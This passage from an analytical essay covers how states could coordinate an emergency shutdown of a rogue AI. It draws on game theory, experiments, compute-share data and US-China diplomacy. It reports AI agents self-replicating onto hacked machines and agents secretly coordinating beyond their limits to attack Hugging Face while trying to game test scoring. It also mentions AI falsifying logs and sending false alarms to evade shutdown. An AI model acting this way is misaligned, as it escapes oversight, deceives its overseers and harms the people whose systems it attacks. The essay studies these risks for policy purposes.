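If the range in which the threshold might lie is narrow enough, each member's contribution is likely enough to be decisive that contributing is worthwhile. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted a dividing line between ranges where cooperation survives and ranges where it fails, and their experiment strongly supported the prediction. The range that cooperation can survive may be very narrow. Carlsson and colleagues report that the success rate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment was zero when the threshold lay between 140 and 160.

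Carlsson and colleagues then compared this game with a weakest-link version, in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. In both versions, players could exchange pledges before contributing. The table gives the average chance of success.

| What has to reach the threshold | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every player's own contribution (15; 14 to 16; 10 to 20) | 90% | 46% | 15% |
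| The group's total (150; 140 to 160; 100 to 200) | 60% | 74% | 50% |

Theory had suggested the opposite pattern. With a wide range, the weakest-link game still has equilibria in which everyone contributes, because each player can still spoil the result, while the game based on totals has no such symmetric equilibrium. In the experiment, uncertainty made no significant difference to results in the game based on totals and badly hurt them in the weakest-link game. Average contributions hardly changed in either game, but in the weakest-link game a few people now gave very little. With the wide range, 5% gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include at least one such person, and 40% of the groups did have a member who gave too little for any chance of success.

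The result for totals conflicts with Barrett and Dannenberg's, and Carlsson and colleagues suggest that practice may explain the difference. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had five practice rounds, in which they may have learned that people broke their pledges. In the later experiment, under uncertainty, they gave only about half of what they had promised. Carlsson's players had no practice rounds and mostly kept their word. This explanation is tentative, but it is worrying because governments have a lot of experience with one another's broken promises.

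In an emergency stop, governments might be uncertain about the threshold, meaning how many machines they had to switch off, or how thoroughly each host had to search, before a rogue AI could no longer recover. They might also be uncertain about the damage, meaning how much harm the AI would do if it survived. If the experimental results apply to this case, a request that lists specific sites and a deadline should increase cooperation more than a better estimate of the harm would. However, the players in these experiments all knew that the threat was real, which a government receiving a foreign warning might doubt.

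### From students to governments

The sums at stake were small. Van Huyck's students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Higher stakes alone may not change much, since Brandts and Cooper's large rewards worked no better than their small ones. The ratio of cost to benefit should matter more, but 70% of Carlsson's groups failed despite a favourable ratio when players could not communicate. Contributing 15 tokens cost them €2.75 after their own return, less than a fifth of the €15 loss they were trying to avoid.

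Governments also have intelligence services, so they can learn more than van Huyck's students, who were mostly told only the smallest effort. More information about the past would probably not have changed the students' outcome. Announcing everyone's effort seems to have made little difference. Riedl's players could look up every earlier choice by every member, but the groups of 24 without partner choice still collapsed. Intelligence would be more valuable if it showed what another state was doing at that moment, because governments could then respond to each other's actions, as Harrison and Hirshleifer's second players did, instead of guessing.

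Repeated play helped fixed pairs build trust, but in large groups it let one player's low effort spread to the rest. States might get only one attempt at a stop, so first-round behaviour is the closest comparison. In Riedl's groups of 24 without partner choice, only about 7% of players chose 1, the lowest effort level, in the first round, but every group had at least one such player.

Governments may do better than students. They decide after discussion among many officials, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of five players coordinated better when each player was a team instead of an individual. A stop might also depend on only three or four states, and some laboratory groups of that size succeeded. However, the students in these experiments all had the same payoffs and could all choose 7, whereas governments have different payoffs and some cannot do the equivalent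 of choosing 7.

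## Which AI emergencies one refusing state can spoil

In the basic laboratory game, pairs usually reached the best outcome and groups of fourteen or more never did. The chances of an emergency stop succeeding therefore depend heavily on how many states could each spoil it by refusing. That number depends on how much computing the stop can safely leave running.

### How much computing a stop can leave running

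A stop succeeds if the computing that is still running, and that the rogue AI or the forbidden project can use, stays below a *danger threshold*. This is the amount with which the AI or the project could still cause a catastrophe, or recover and cause one later. Let sᵢ be host i's share of the world's AI computing, rᵢ the fraction of it that the host leaves running, and uᵢ the fraction of those running machines that the AI or the project can use. With a danger threshold of D, the stop succeeds if:

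s₁r₁u₁ + s₂r₂u₂ + … + sₙrₙuₙ < D

A state that refuses outright leaves everything running, so its r is 1. Its refusal still does no harm if its u is zero, for instance because the AI cannot reach the network its machines are on.

Suppose five countries host all the computing, with shares of 55, 25, 10, 6 and 4%, and the AI can use whatever they leave running. The last column of the table gives the result of the earlier all-or-nothing formula for the pivotal hosts, assuming that each loses half as much by complying as it gains from success.

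| Danger threshold | Pivotal hosts | Hosts that can refuse harmlessly | Confidence each pivotal host needs in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 55%, 25% | 10%, 6%, 4% | 50% |
| 5% | 55%, 25%, 10%, 6% | 4% | 79% |
| 1% | All five | None | 84% |

If the danger threshold is 22%, the three smallest hosts can all refuse without spoiling the stop, because together they leave only 20% running. If the threshold is 1%, any one of the five hosts can spoil it. An emergency stop is therefore a threshold good that becomes a weakest-link good, requiring every host to take part, once the danger threshold is no higher than the smallest host's share.

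In between, whether a state is pivotal can depend on who else refuses. If the threshold is 15%, the stop still works if either the host with 10% or the host with 6% refuses alone, but it fails if both refuse, because 16% keeps running. Each would like to be the one that refuses, so they are in a game of Chicken.

Harmless refusals also use up the margin for error. If the three small hosts refuse when the threshold is 22%, the stop fails if the largest host misses just under 4% of its own machines. When the threshold is 1%, the stop fails if the largest host misses 2% of its machines, even if all five governments are complying in good faith. At a threshold that low, how thoroughly the largest host stops its machines can matter as much as whether the smallest host is willing to take part.

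### Why running a model takes less hardware than training it

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, but the finished model can run on just a few. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses this difference to explain why governments would find it much easier to restrain training than to contain a dangerous model that already existed. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights while feeding it an enormous amount of data, and has to divide the work among thousands of chips to finish within months. Running the finished model only requires enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce answers at a useful rate.

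The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte and would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of AI computing. More than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres, some of them still under construction, amount to the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of all deployed AI computing, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million, which is rough but precise enough to show how far apart the possible danger thresholds are.

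| What the AI or the project needs | H100s or equivalent | Share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| A training run ten times the size of a large current one | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| A large current training run | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| A smaller leading run | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| One running copy of a large model | 13 | 0.00003% |

A country that kept back a thousand chips would have too few to train a leading model in any reasonable time, but it could run more than seventy copies of an existing one.

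The threshold for training also depends on how long the stop has to last. A run that needs 100,000 chips for three months could, in principle, use 10,000 chips for thirty months. A country with 10,000 chips could therefore spoil a three-year stop by refusing to join, but not a three-month one.

Better algorithms also lower the threshold, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a 22% threshold in the five-host example would fall to about 7% after one year, making the third host pivotal, and to about 2% after two years, making all five pivotal. At the fastest rate, all five would be pivotal within the first year.

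As the world's stock of AI chips grows, a project that needs a fixed number of them needs a smaller share of the total, which lowers the threshold further. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling chips if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

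Nobody currently knows where the danger threshold lies. Barnett points out that developers cannot tell what abilities a system will have until they have trained it, and that governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return. Governments would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the threshold, and this kind of uncertainty badly damaged cooperation in several of the laboratory experiments.

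### Which countries hold the hardware

The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report based on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

Other counts put China's share higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China in 2025. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives the same two figures, with less than 5% for the European Union and about 5% for everyone else. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives the United States 46% and China 21%, but his figures cover all computing, including ordinary servers. He expects China's share to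 reach 30% by 2030 (Li, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicts an American share of 80% by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026).

For a stop aimed at training, the counts of AI chips are the ones that matter. If a rogue AI could also run on ordinary servers, Wu's broader count would be more appropriate. By any of these counts, the United States and China would both be pivotal at a threshold of 5%, and hardly any other country would be.

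A small share of the world's chips can still exceed a low threshold. The 5% that MUFG assigns to "other" countries would be about 2.2 million H100s, enough for 22 training runs of 100,000 chips each. But those chips are spread over many countries and owners, and few governments could bring 100,000 of them together. A growing American share does not by itself make the rest of the world harmless. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in the United States, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

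Distributed training, which links chips at separate sites to train one model, could let more states spoil an emergency response by refusing to join. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that it could allow several sites with around 5,000 chips each to carry out a large training run together. They also observe that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Export controls can achieve this, but advances in distributed training would undo some of the benefit.

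A government or company may be able to use or switch off chips in another country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the US government might be able to reach some hardware abroad through its American owners. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If China refused to join a stop, the countries hosting the rented chips could cut off China's access to them, which would leave a forbidden Chinese project with less computing than usual. A rogue AI could also rent computing abroad, so the countries that host it may change from day to day.

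### Whether AI systems can spread or coordinate

If a rogue AI can copy itself to new machines, a shutdown that leaves one copy running may only delay it. One copy that doubled daily would become more than 16,000 in two weeks if it could find enough hardware.

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research reported that AI models in a laboratory test had broken into other computers, copied themselves there and used the copies to attack further machines. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). In a Palisade simulation, one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a figure the group called an upper limit. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulation assumed an endless supply of targets, while in the real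 test the computers were weakly defended and the researchers told the models which ones to attack. The models were also instructed to spread, so the test did not show whether they would try it unprompted.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests the separate skills that an AI would need to spread, such as setting up a working copy of itself on other machines. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to be able to spread, but a pass is harder to interpret, because the model would still have to combine the skills while people were trying to stop it.

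Surviving may be harder for a rogue AI than spreading, because people would be trying to stop it in any real emergency. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR concluded that the agents AI companies were using internally in early 2026 could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected robustness to increase as capabilities advanced. Colgan and colleagues, writing in October, thought that some agents already seemed able to move rapidly to almost any device.

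The best-documented case of agents coordinating outside their limits is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, which began less than three days after the first message. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

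Some of what METR found would be worrying in a larger emergency. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A later agent took over much of the organising from the one that started the exchange, so removing a few members might not do much to stop such a group. The speed is a problem too, since governments would struggle to agree on a shared response in three days.

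The incident does not show that these agents could have survived a shutdown. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that they still depended on runs their developer had started. METR does not know why so many ended then. Redwood Research, whose staff member took part in METR's investigation, notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope.

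The evidence so far is reason to take self-spreading AI seriously, but it doesn't show that one surviving copy would always be enough to restart an emergency. However, the earlier tests used models that developers have since surpassed, so they are better evidence of what was possible in early 2026 than of what is possible now.

### Four kinds of emergency

The number of pivotal states differs a great deal between the emergencies that a government might call a loss of control.

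| Emergency | What has to survive for the stop to fail | Pivotal states | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI on one located cluster that cannot move | That cluster | Its host | One state supplies it for everyone |
| A halt to large training runs | Enough chips for a forbidden run | The United States, China and possibly a few others | Threshold |
| A rogue AI that copies itself across borders | Possibly a single copy | Potentially every state with suitable hardware | Close to weakest-link |
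| A system that a state runs on purpose | The hardware that the state gives it | That state | None that the state wants to supply |

If the rogue AI runs on a single cluster whose location is known, the host state can prevent a shutdown by itself, but there is no coordination problem. Other states can concentrate their evidence, money and pressure on that one government, which is much easier than holding a large coalition together. If the AI then moves some of its work to a second country, either host can prevent a full shutdown, and each has to trust the other.

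At least while large training runs need large numbers of chips, most countries could refuse to join a halt and still be unable to carry out a forbidden run. A halt to training is therefore less fragile than "one defector makes the stop fail" suggests. The number of countries that could carry out a forbidden run depends on the size of the run and the length of the halt. A short halt to runs of a million chips might depend on two or three states, while a long halt to runs of 10,000 chips could depend on a few dozen.

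A rogue AI that spreads by itself is the case most like the islanders and their dykes. Any state with a copy may decide the outcome, and a state with none today could have one tomorrow, so nobody would have a reliable list of the states that had to act. The weakest-link rule still doesn't fit this case exactly. Barnett notes that an AI could spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Complying countries could also secure their own machines, so that a surviving copy in a hold-out state had little hardware to spread to. Its growth would then depend on the chips in that state, and it would take more than a single copy to pose a danger.

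The fourth case is different because the state does not want the stop to succeed. A system that obeys the government running it is not a rogue AI, but its hardware can still be rogue compute. Such a state would refuse even if it were certain the others would comply, and that certainty may make refusal more attractive, since it would then have the only such system still running. The other states would have to change what it stands to gain or lose, or cut off or attack its hardware.

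Even a small state could spoil emergency action if the model already exists, because running it takes few chips. Barnett suggests that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips or keep military data centres out of any inspection. In other cases, a government may sincerely believe it controls a system that foreign experts think has escaped. Better evidence could change its mind, and it would then face the same decision as any other host.

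### One incautious country

In an essay, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, makes the case for treating every state as pivotal. The team wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. It accepts that a single incautious project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". A partial halt could even make matters worse by slowing the careful countries and letting reckless ones get ahead.

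MIRI replies that most countries lack the chips for such a project and could not make them. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three Korean and American companies supply most of the memory they need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore deny new chips to everyone else. Outsiders would become less able to train a dangerous model as their existing chips wore out and became obsolete.

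This argument greatly reduces the number of pivotal states, but several remain. The coalition has to include China and every other country that already has a very large number of advanced chips. MIRI itself says that a halt without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk.

The argument also depends on how quickly algorithms improve outside the coalition. MIRI thinks a state with little computing would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. An outsider with a hundredth of the computing it needs would close the gap in a little over four years at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, and in about fourteen months at the fastest. Those rates reflect the work of the whole field, so an isolated country would probably take longer, but it would take less time if researchers elsewhere kept publishing their methods.

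A ban on new chips would come too late in a sudden emergency, because a state that refused to shut down would still have its existing chips, which would take years to wear out. MIRI's reply is therefore much stronger for a long halt to training than for an emergency stop, unless the coalition has already kept the hardware out of the countries most likely to refuse.

The reply is weakest once a dangerous model exists, because a few chips are enough to run it and almost any country has those. Deleting the model may not solve the problem. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Even if a state deleted all its copies, its rivals might therefore keep theirs as a precaution.

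## Why a state might refuse to shut down

A state that could spoil an emergency stop might refuse to take part for any of five reasons. It may be unable to act. It may doubt that the alarm is real, or believe the alarm but doubt that other states will act. It may hope to pull ahead of rivals that do shut down. Or it may be willing to shut down but want to be paid first.

One inequality helps to keep these reasons apart. A state complies if:

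p × d × L > c + a

Here p is the probability the state assigns to the alarm being real, and d is how much its compliance raises the chance of averting the loss. L is the size of that loss to the state, c is the cost of stopping, and a is the advantage the state gives up by stopping.

Suppose L is 100, c is 10 and a is 15, so the state gives up 25 by complying. If it thinks the alarm is 30% likely to be real (p = 0.3) and that its compliance would raise the chance of averting the loss by 90 percentage points (d = 0.9), it expects a benefit of 27 and complies. If d falls to 0.5, the benefit falls to 15 and the state refuses, because it needs better assurances about its partners. If d stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.2, the benefit is 18 and the state again refuses, this time because it needs better evidence that the alarm is real.

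| Reason for refusing | Effect on the inequality | What might change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot act | None: the state may want to comply | Legal powers, trained staff, help in finding the machines |
| It doubts the alarm | p is low | Evidence that it can check for itself |
| It doubts the others | d is low | Proof that the others are acting |
| It hopes to gain a lead | a is high | Anything that makes carrying on less profitable |
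| It wants to be paid | Possibly none: complying may already be worthwhile | A payment, or a convincing refusal to pay |

A low d can arise because a state expects the others to refuse, which would make its own shutdown useless, or because it expects them to succeed without it. News that every other country is shutting down would persuade a state with the first expectation to comply, but would encourage a state with the second to free ride.

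Other governments may find it hard to tell why a state is refusing. A state that hopes to gain a lead would rather say that it doubts the evidence or cannot find the machines, because both sound more respectable. It could also agree to stop and secretly carry on. A state that wants money can exaggerate its costs. If other governments misjudge the reason, they may send technical advisers to a government that is stalling, or threaten one that has no legal power over its data centres.

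### When doubt turns into temptation

Take two states that each host part of a rogue AI, so that either can spoil the stop by refusing. Both think the alarm is 30% likely to be real. If both stop, they have a 90% chance of averting the loss, and otherwise they have none. A state that keeps its computing running while the other stops gains a lead worth 15, and the state that stopped loses 15. With the same costs as before, this state's expected results are:

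| | The other state stops | The other state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | −13 | −55 |
| This state refuses | −15 | −30 |

This is an assurance game, since each state does best by matching the other. But a state that stops gains only 2 if the other cooperates and loses 25 if it doesn't, so it has to be about 93% sure the other will cooperate before it will stop.

A slightly more valuable lead turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. If the lead is worth 20, a state that refuses while the other stops gets −10, rather than the −13 it would get by stopping too. Each state then refuses, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −30.

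Doubt about the alarm can have the same effect. With the lead back at 15, the two states are in an assurance game if they put the chance of a real emergency above about 28%. Between 11% and 28% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both stopped, but each would gain by carrying on while the other stopped. Below 11%, neither wants a stop. Better evidence could therefore move two rivals out of a prisoner's dilemma even if they remained just as competitive.

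### Why states must know what the others believe

Suppose both governments privately put the chance of a real emergency at 40%. That is well above 28%, so a stop would be worthwhile for both. They may still refuse if neither knows what the other believes.

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced *global games*, a method for analysing this problem, in 1993. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin popularised it in 1998 by using it to explain currency crises, in which each speculator wants to attack a currency only if enough others do. In a global game, each player gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the situation and must guess what the others have seen.

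In the two-state example, suppose the governments' estimates are always close, but each thinks the other's is as likely to be lower as higher. A state whose estimate is 28% would stop only if it were almost certain that the other would too. But there is an even chance that the other's estimate is below 28%, in which case the other refuses. So a state at 28% refuses, and so does one slightly above it. The other state can work this out, so it refuses at slightly higher estimates too. As this reasoning repeats, the threshold for stopping rises to about 56%, where stopping is worthwhile even if the other state is only as likely to stop as to refuse.

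If both states' estimates lie between 28% and 56%, each privately believes the danger is serious enough to justify a joint stop, but the stop still fails.

Adding states raises the bar sharply. A state whose estimate is exactly at the bar gains from complying only if every other state's estimate is higher, and with n states the chance of that is 1 in n. With three states that all have to act, the bar rises to 83%. With four, even a state that was certain of the danger would refuse. Larger stakes lower the bar substantially. If the loss were ten times as large, twenty states would face the same 56% bar that two face here.

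The problem shrinks if the alarm is *common knowledge*, meaning that every state knows of it, every state knows that every state knows, and so on. If both governments have examined the same evidence together and agreed on 40%, each can shut down expecting the other to do the same. Both may still refuse, but that is no longer the only possible outcome.

A joint briefing would create common knowledge more reliably than two secret ones. Exchanging messages is also less reliable, because whoever sends the last confirmation cannot be sure that it arrived. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein showed that, in theory, this small doubt can prevent cooperation no matter how many confirmations get through.

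Coordination is probably less fragile than these models suggest. In a 2004 experiment, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels compared groups in which everyone saw the same information with groups in which each player got private information. Behaviour differed little, though shared information brought players somewhat closer to the best outcome. Governments should still share evidence openly, but a shutdown need not fail just because they don't all have the same information.

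### Would a state that understood the danger refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that most of this problem would disappear if governments understood what superintelligence would do. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a state that understood this would have no reason to race ahead, because the winner would die along with everyone else. It would want to join a ban and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them, because its leaders understand that a nuclear war has no winners.

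In the inequality, they are claiming that p is close to 1, L is everything the state has, and a is zero or less. If p is 0.95 and a is zero, with L and c still at 100 and 10, a state should comply even if doing so raises the chance of averting the loss by only 11 percentage points. It is also not tempted to carry on while the others stop, so the prisoner's dilemma cannot arise.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a leader might gamble on building AI if they thought it had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If that leader values survival at 100, the gamble is worth taking whenever the prize is worth more than about 5.3 on the same scale. If the leader also expects a rival to build the system anyway, the 5% risk exists either way, so an even smaller prize would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the evidence does not support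 such odds, since nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on states believing that superintelligence would be suicide, and the two most important states do not currently seem to believe this. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese President Xi Jinping has said that the technology must develop under human control. Even Xi's position is far from the belief their argument requires. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether world leaders will come to hold it.

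A government could be convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone and still doubt a particular alarm, thinking that the system its rival wanted shut down was an ordinary one with a security fault. The argument is therefore stronger for a standing ban on superintelligence than for an emergency stop, where p depends on evidence that may be only a few hours old.

The argument also assumes that leaders will act to preserve their countries. I think most would if the danger were immediate and obvious, but a leader about to lose a war or face a coup has less to lose than the population does, and may accept a risk that nobody else in the country would. North Korea is an awkward example for the argument because, although it has not used nuclear weapons, it did build them despite heavy sanctions. A ban on superintelligence would forbid building it, and a state could tell itself that it was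 building a deterrent.

The hardest condition to meet in an emergency stop is that no state can safely gain by carrying on. Perhaps nobody could profit from an uncontrolled superintelligence, but a stop could also halt useful systems that are far less capable. A state that kept those running while its rivals switched theirs off would gain commercially and perhaps militarily. It might also continue a training run, hoping to stop just before the danger point, although nobody knows where that point is.

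One version of the argument needs much less agreement. If a state values the possible loss at 10,000, and the burden of stopping plus the lead forgone at 25, then a 1% belief in the alarm is enough to justify stopping when d is 0.9, because the expected benefit is 90. A sceptical government could therefore comply as a precaution. However, a government that reasoned this way would also have to obey many false alarms. And if it thought that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, its a would be enormous too.

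Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a coalition of world powers to pressure leaders who remain unconvinced. Its members would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, and would use force as a last resort. This pressure might deter a small or medium-sized state, but it would be much harder to apply to the United States or China, the states most likely to be pivotal.

### How players in RAND's exercises responded

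A government has to work out what is happening before it can decide whether to shut down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025 to see how American decision-makers might do this. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

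The "Robot Insurgency" scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second round was set one week later. By then the players had confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and started taking over factories.

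In the first round, the players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

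This suggests that a stop could fail in a particularly dangerous way if a government mistook a rogue AI for a foreign attack. Its p would be low, because it wouldn't believe there was a rogue AI. Its a might also be high, because it would be reluctant to switch off militarily useful computing during what looked like the start of a war. If it then mobilised, it would give the other side the same reason to refuse.

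The players found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They doubted that the US government could shut down the affected systems on a broad scale, so even the country with most of the world's AI chips might have been unable to do its part. They also worried that other states would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them.

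Once players in all four exercises knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. Players in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the channel would need its own secure equipment.

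These exercises are better evidence about attribution than about what states would do. Everyone played the American side, so nobody had to decide as a Chinese official whether to believe an American warning. The organisers also told the players the truth after a week. A real government might wait longer, or never get a definite answer.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel like the one those players wanted. US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, and the two sides left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump did not seem eager to go much further. Before meeting Xi in Washington that week, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business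 Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

China and the United States made two commitments on AI at the summit. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they will hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same commitments but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

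The published commitments oblige neither government to report a particular incident, share evidence or shut anything down. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

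On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's own summary did not list these areas.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).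 They also signed a joint peace declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin, which covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the most specific result, and it could make an accidental war less likely while the two governments worked out what had happened. It does not commit either of them to shutting down a rogue AI, and the leaders announced no rules for using the incident channel. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

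If the channel works, it should mostly affect p and d. A prompt warning could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and a live conversation would let each learn what the other believed and intended. The channel would not make a lead less attractive. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official asked by the United States to shut down a data centre would remember both the remark and the restrictions.

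### False and self-serving alarms

A government that receives an alarm has to consider why the other side sent it. A state behind in AI could exaggerate an incident to make the leading state stop while it catches up, and the leading state could ask its rivals to shut down while it quietly carries on. Either might use an alarm as an excuse to inspect foreign data centres. A state whose own company lost control of an AI has an incentive to say nothing, particularly if it expects to be punished for reporting honestly.

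Even a few dishonest alarms can lead a state to refuse genuine ones. Suppose that 5% of suspicious incidents are real emergencies, and that an honest government raises the alarm for 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, for 10% of the others. Its alarms are then about 32% likely to be real. With the figures used earlier, the expected benefit of complying is 29 and the total loss from complying is 25, so the receiving state complies. Now suppose the government also raises self-serving alarms in another 5% of the harmless cases. The chance that an alarm is real drops to 24% and the expected benefit drops to about 22, so the receiving state refuses to comply, even when the alarm is genuine.

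False alarms raised in good faith also do harm. In the first case, complying is the right decision, even though about two alarms in three turn out to be false. Each false alarm needlessly shuts down hospitals' and businesses' computing and makes it harder for ministers to order the next stop. Governments could reduce this harm by first briefly isolating the suspect machines, which would also give them time to look for better evidence. If a state then loses only 3 in total instead of 25, isolation is worthwhile for any alarm that is more than about 3% likely to be real.

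An alarm is more believable if the sender shuts down its own computing first. In the two-state example, a government that tricks its rival into stopping alone gains a lead worth 15. If it has to stop as well, it loses 10 and gains no lead, so faking an alarm no longer makes sense. A shutdown is less convincing from a state that is far behind, because it has little computing to switch off and may willingly accept the loss to stop the leader from advancing.

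Sharing the evidence would be more convincing than any gesture, but it also has problems. Logs detailed enough to prove that an AI has escaped might also reveal how the sender monitors foreign networks, or show the receiver a weakness it could exploit. The AI may have falsified the logs, as the invented system in Colgan and colleagues' example did with its own operator's logs. A capable system with access to official accounts could also send a false alarm, or a false assurance that everything was under control.

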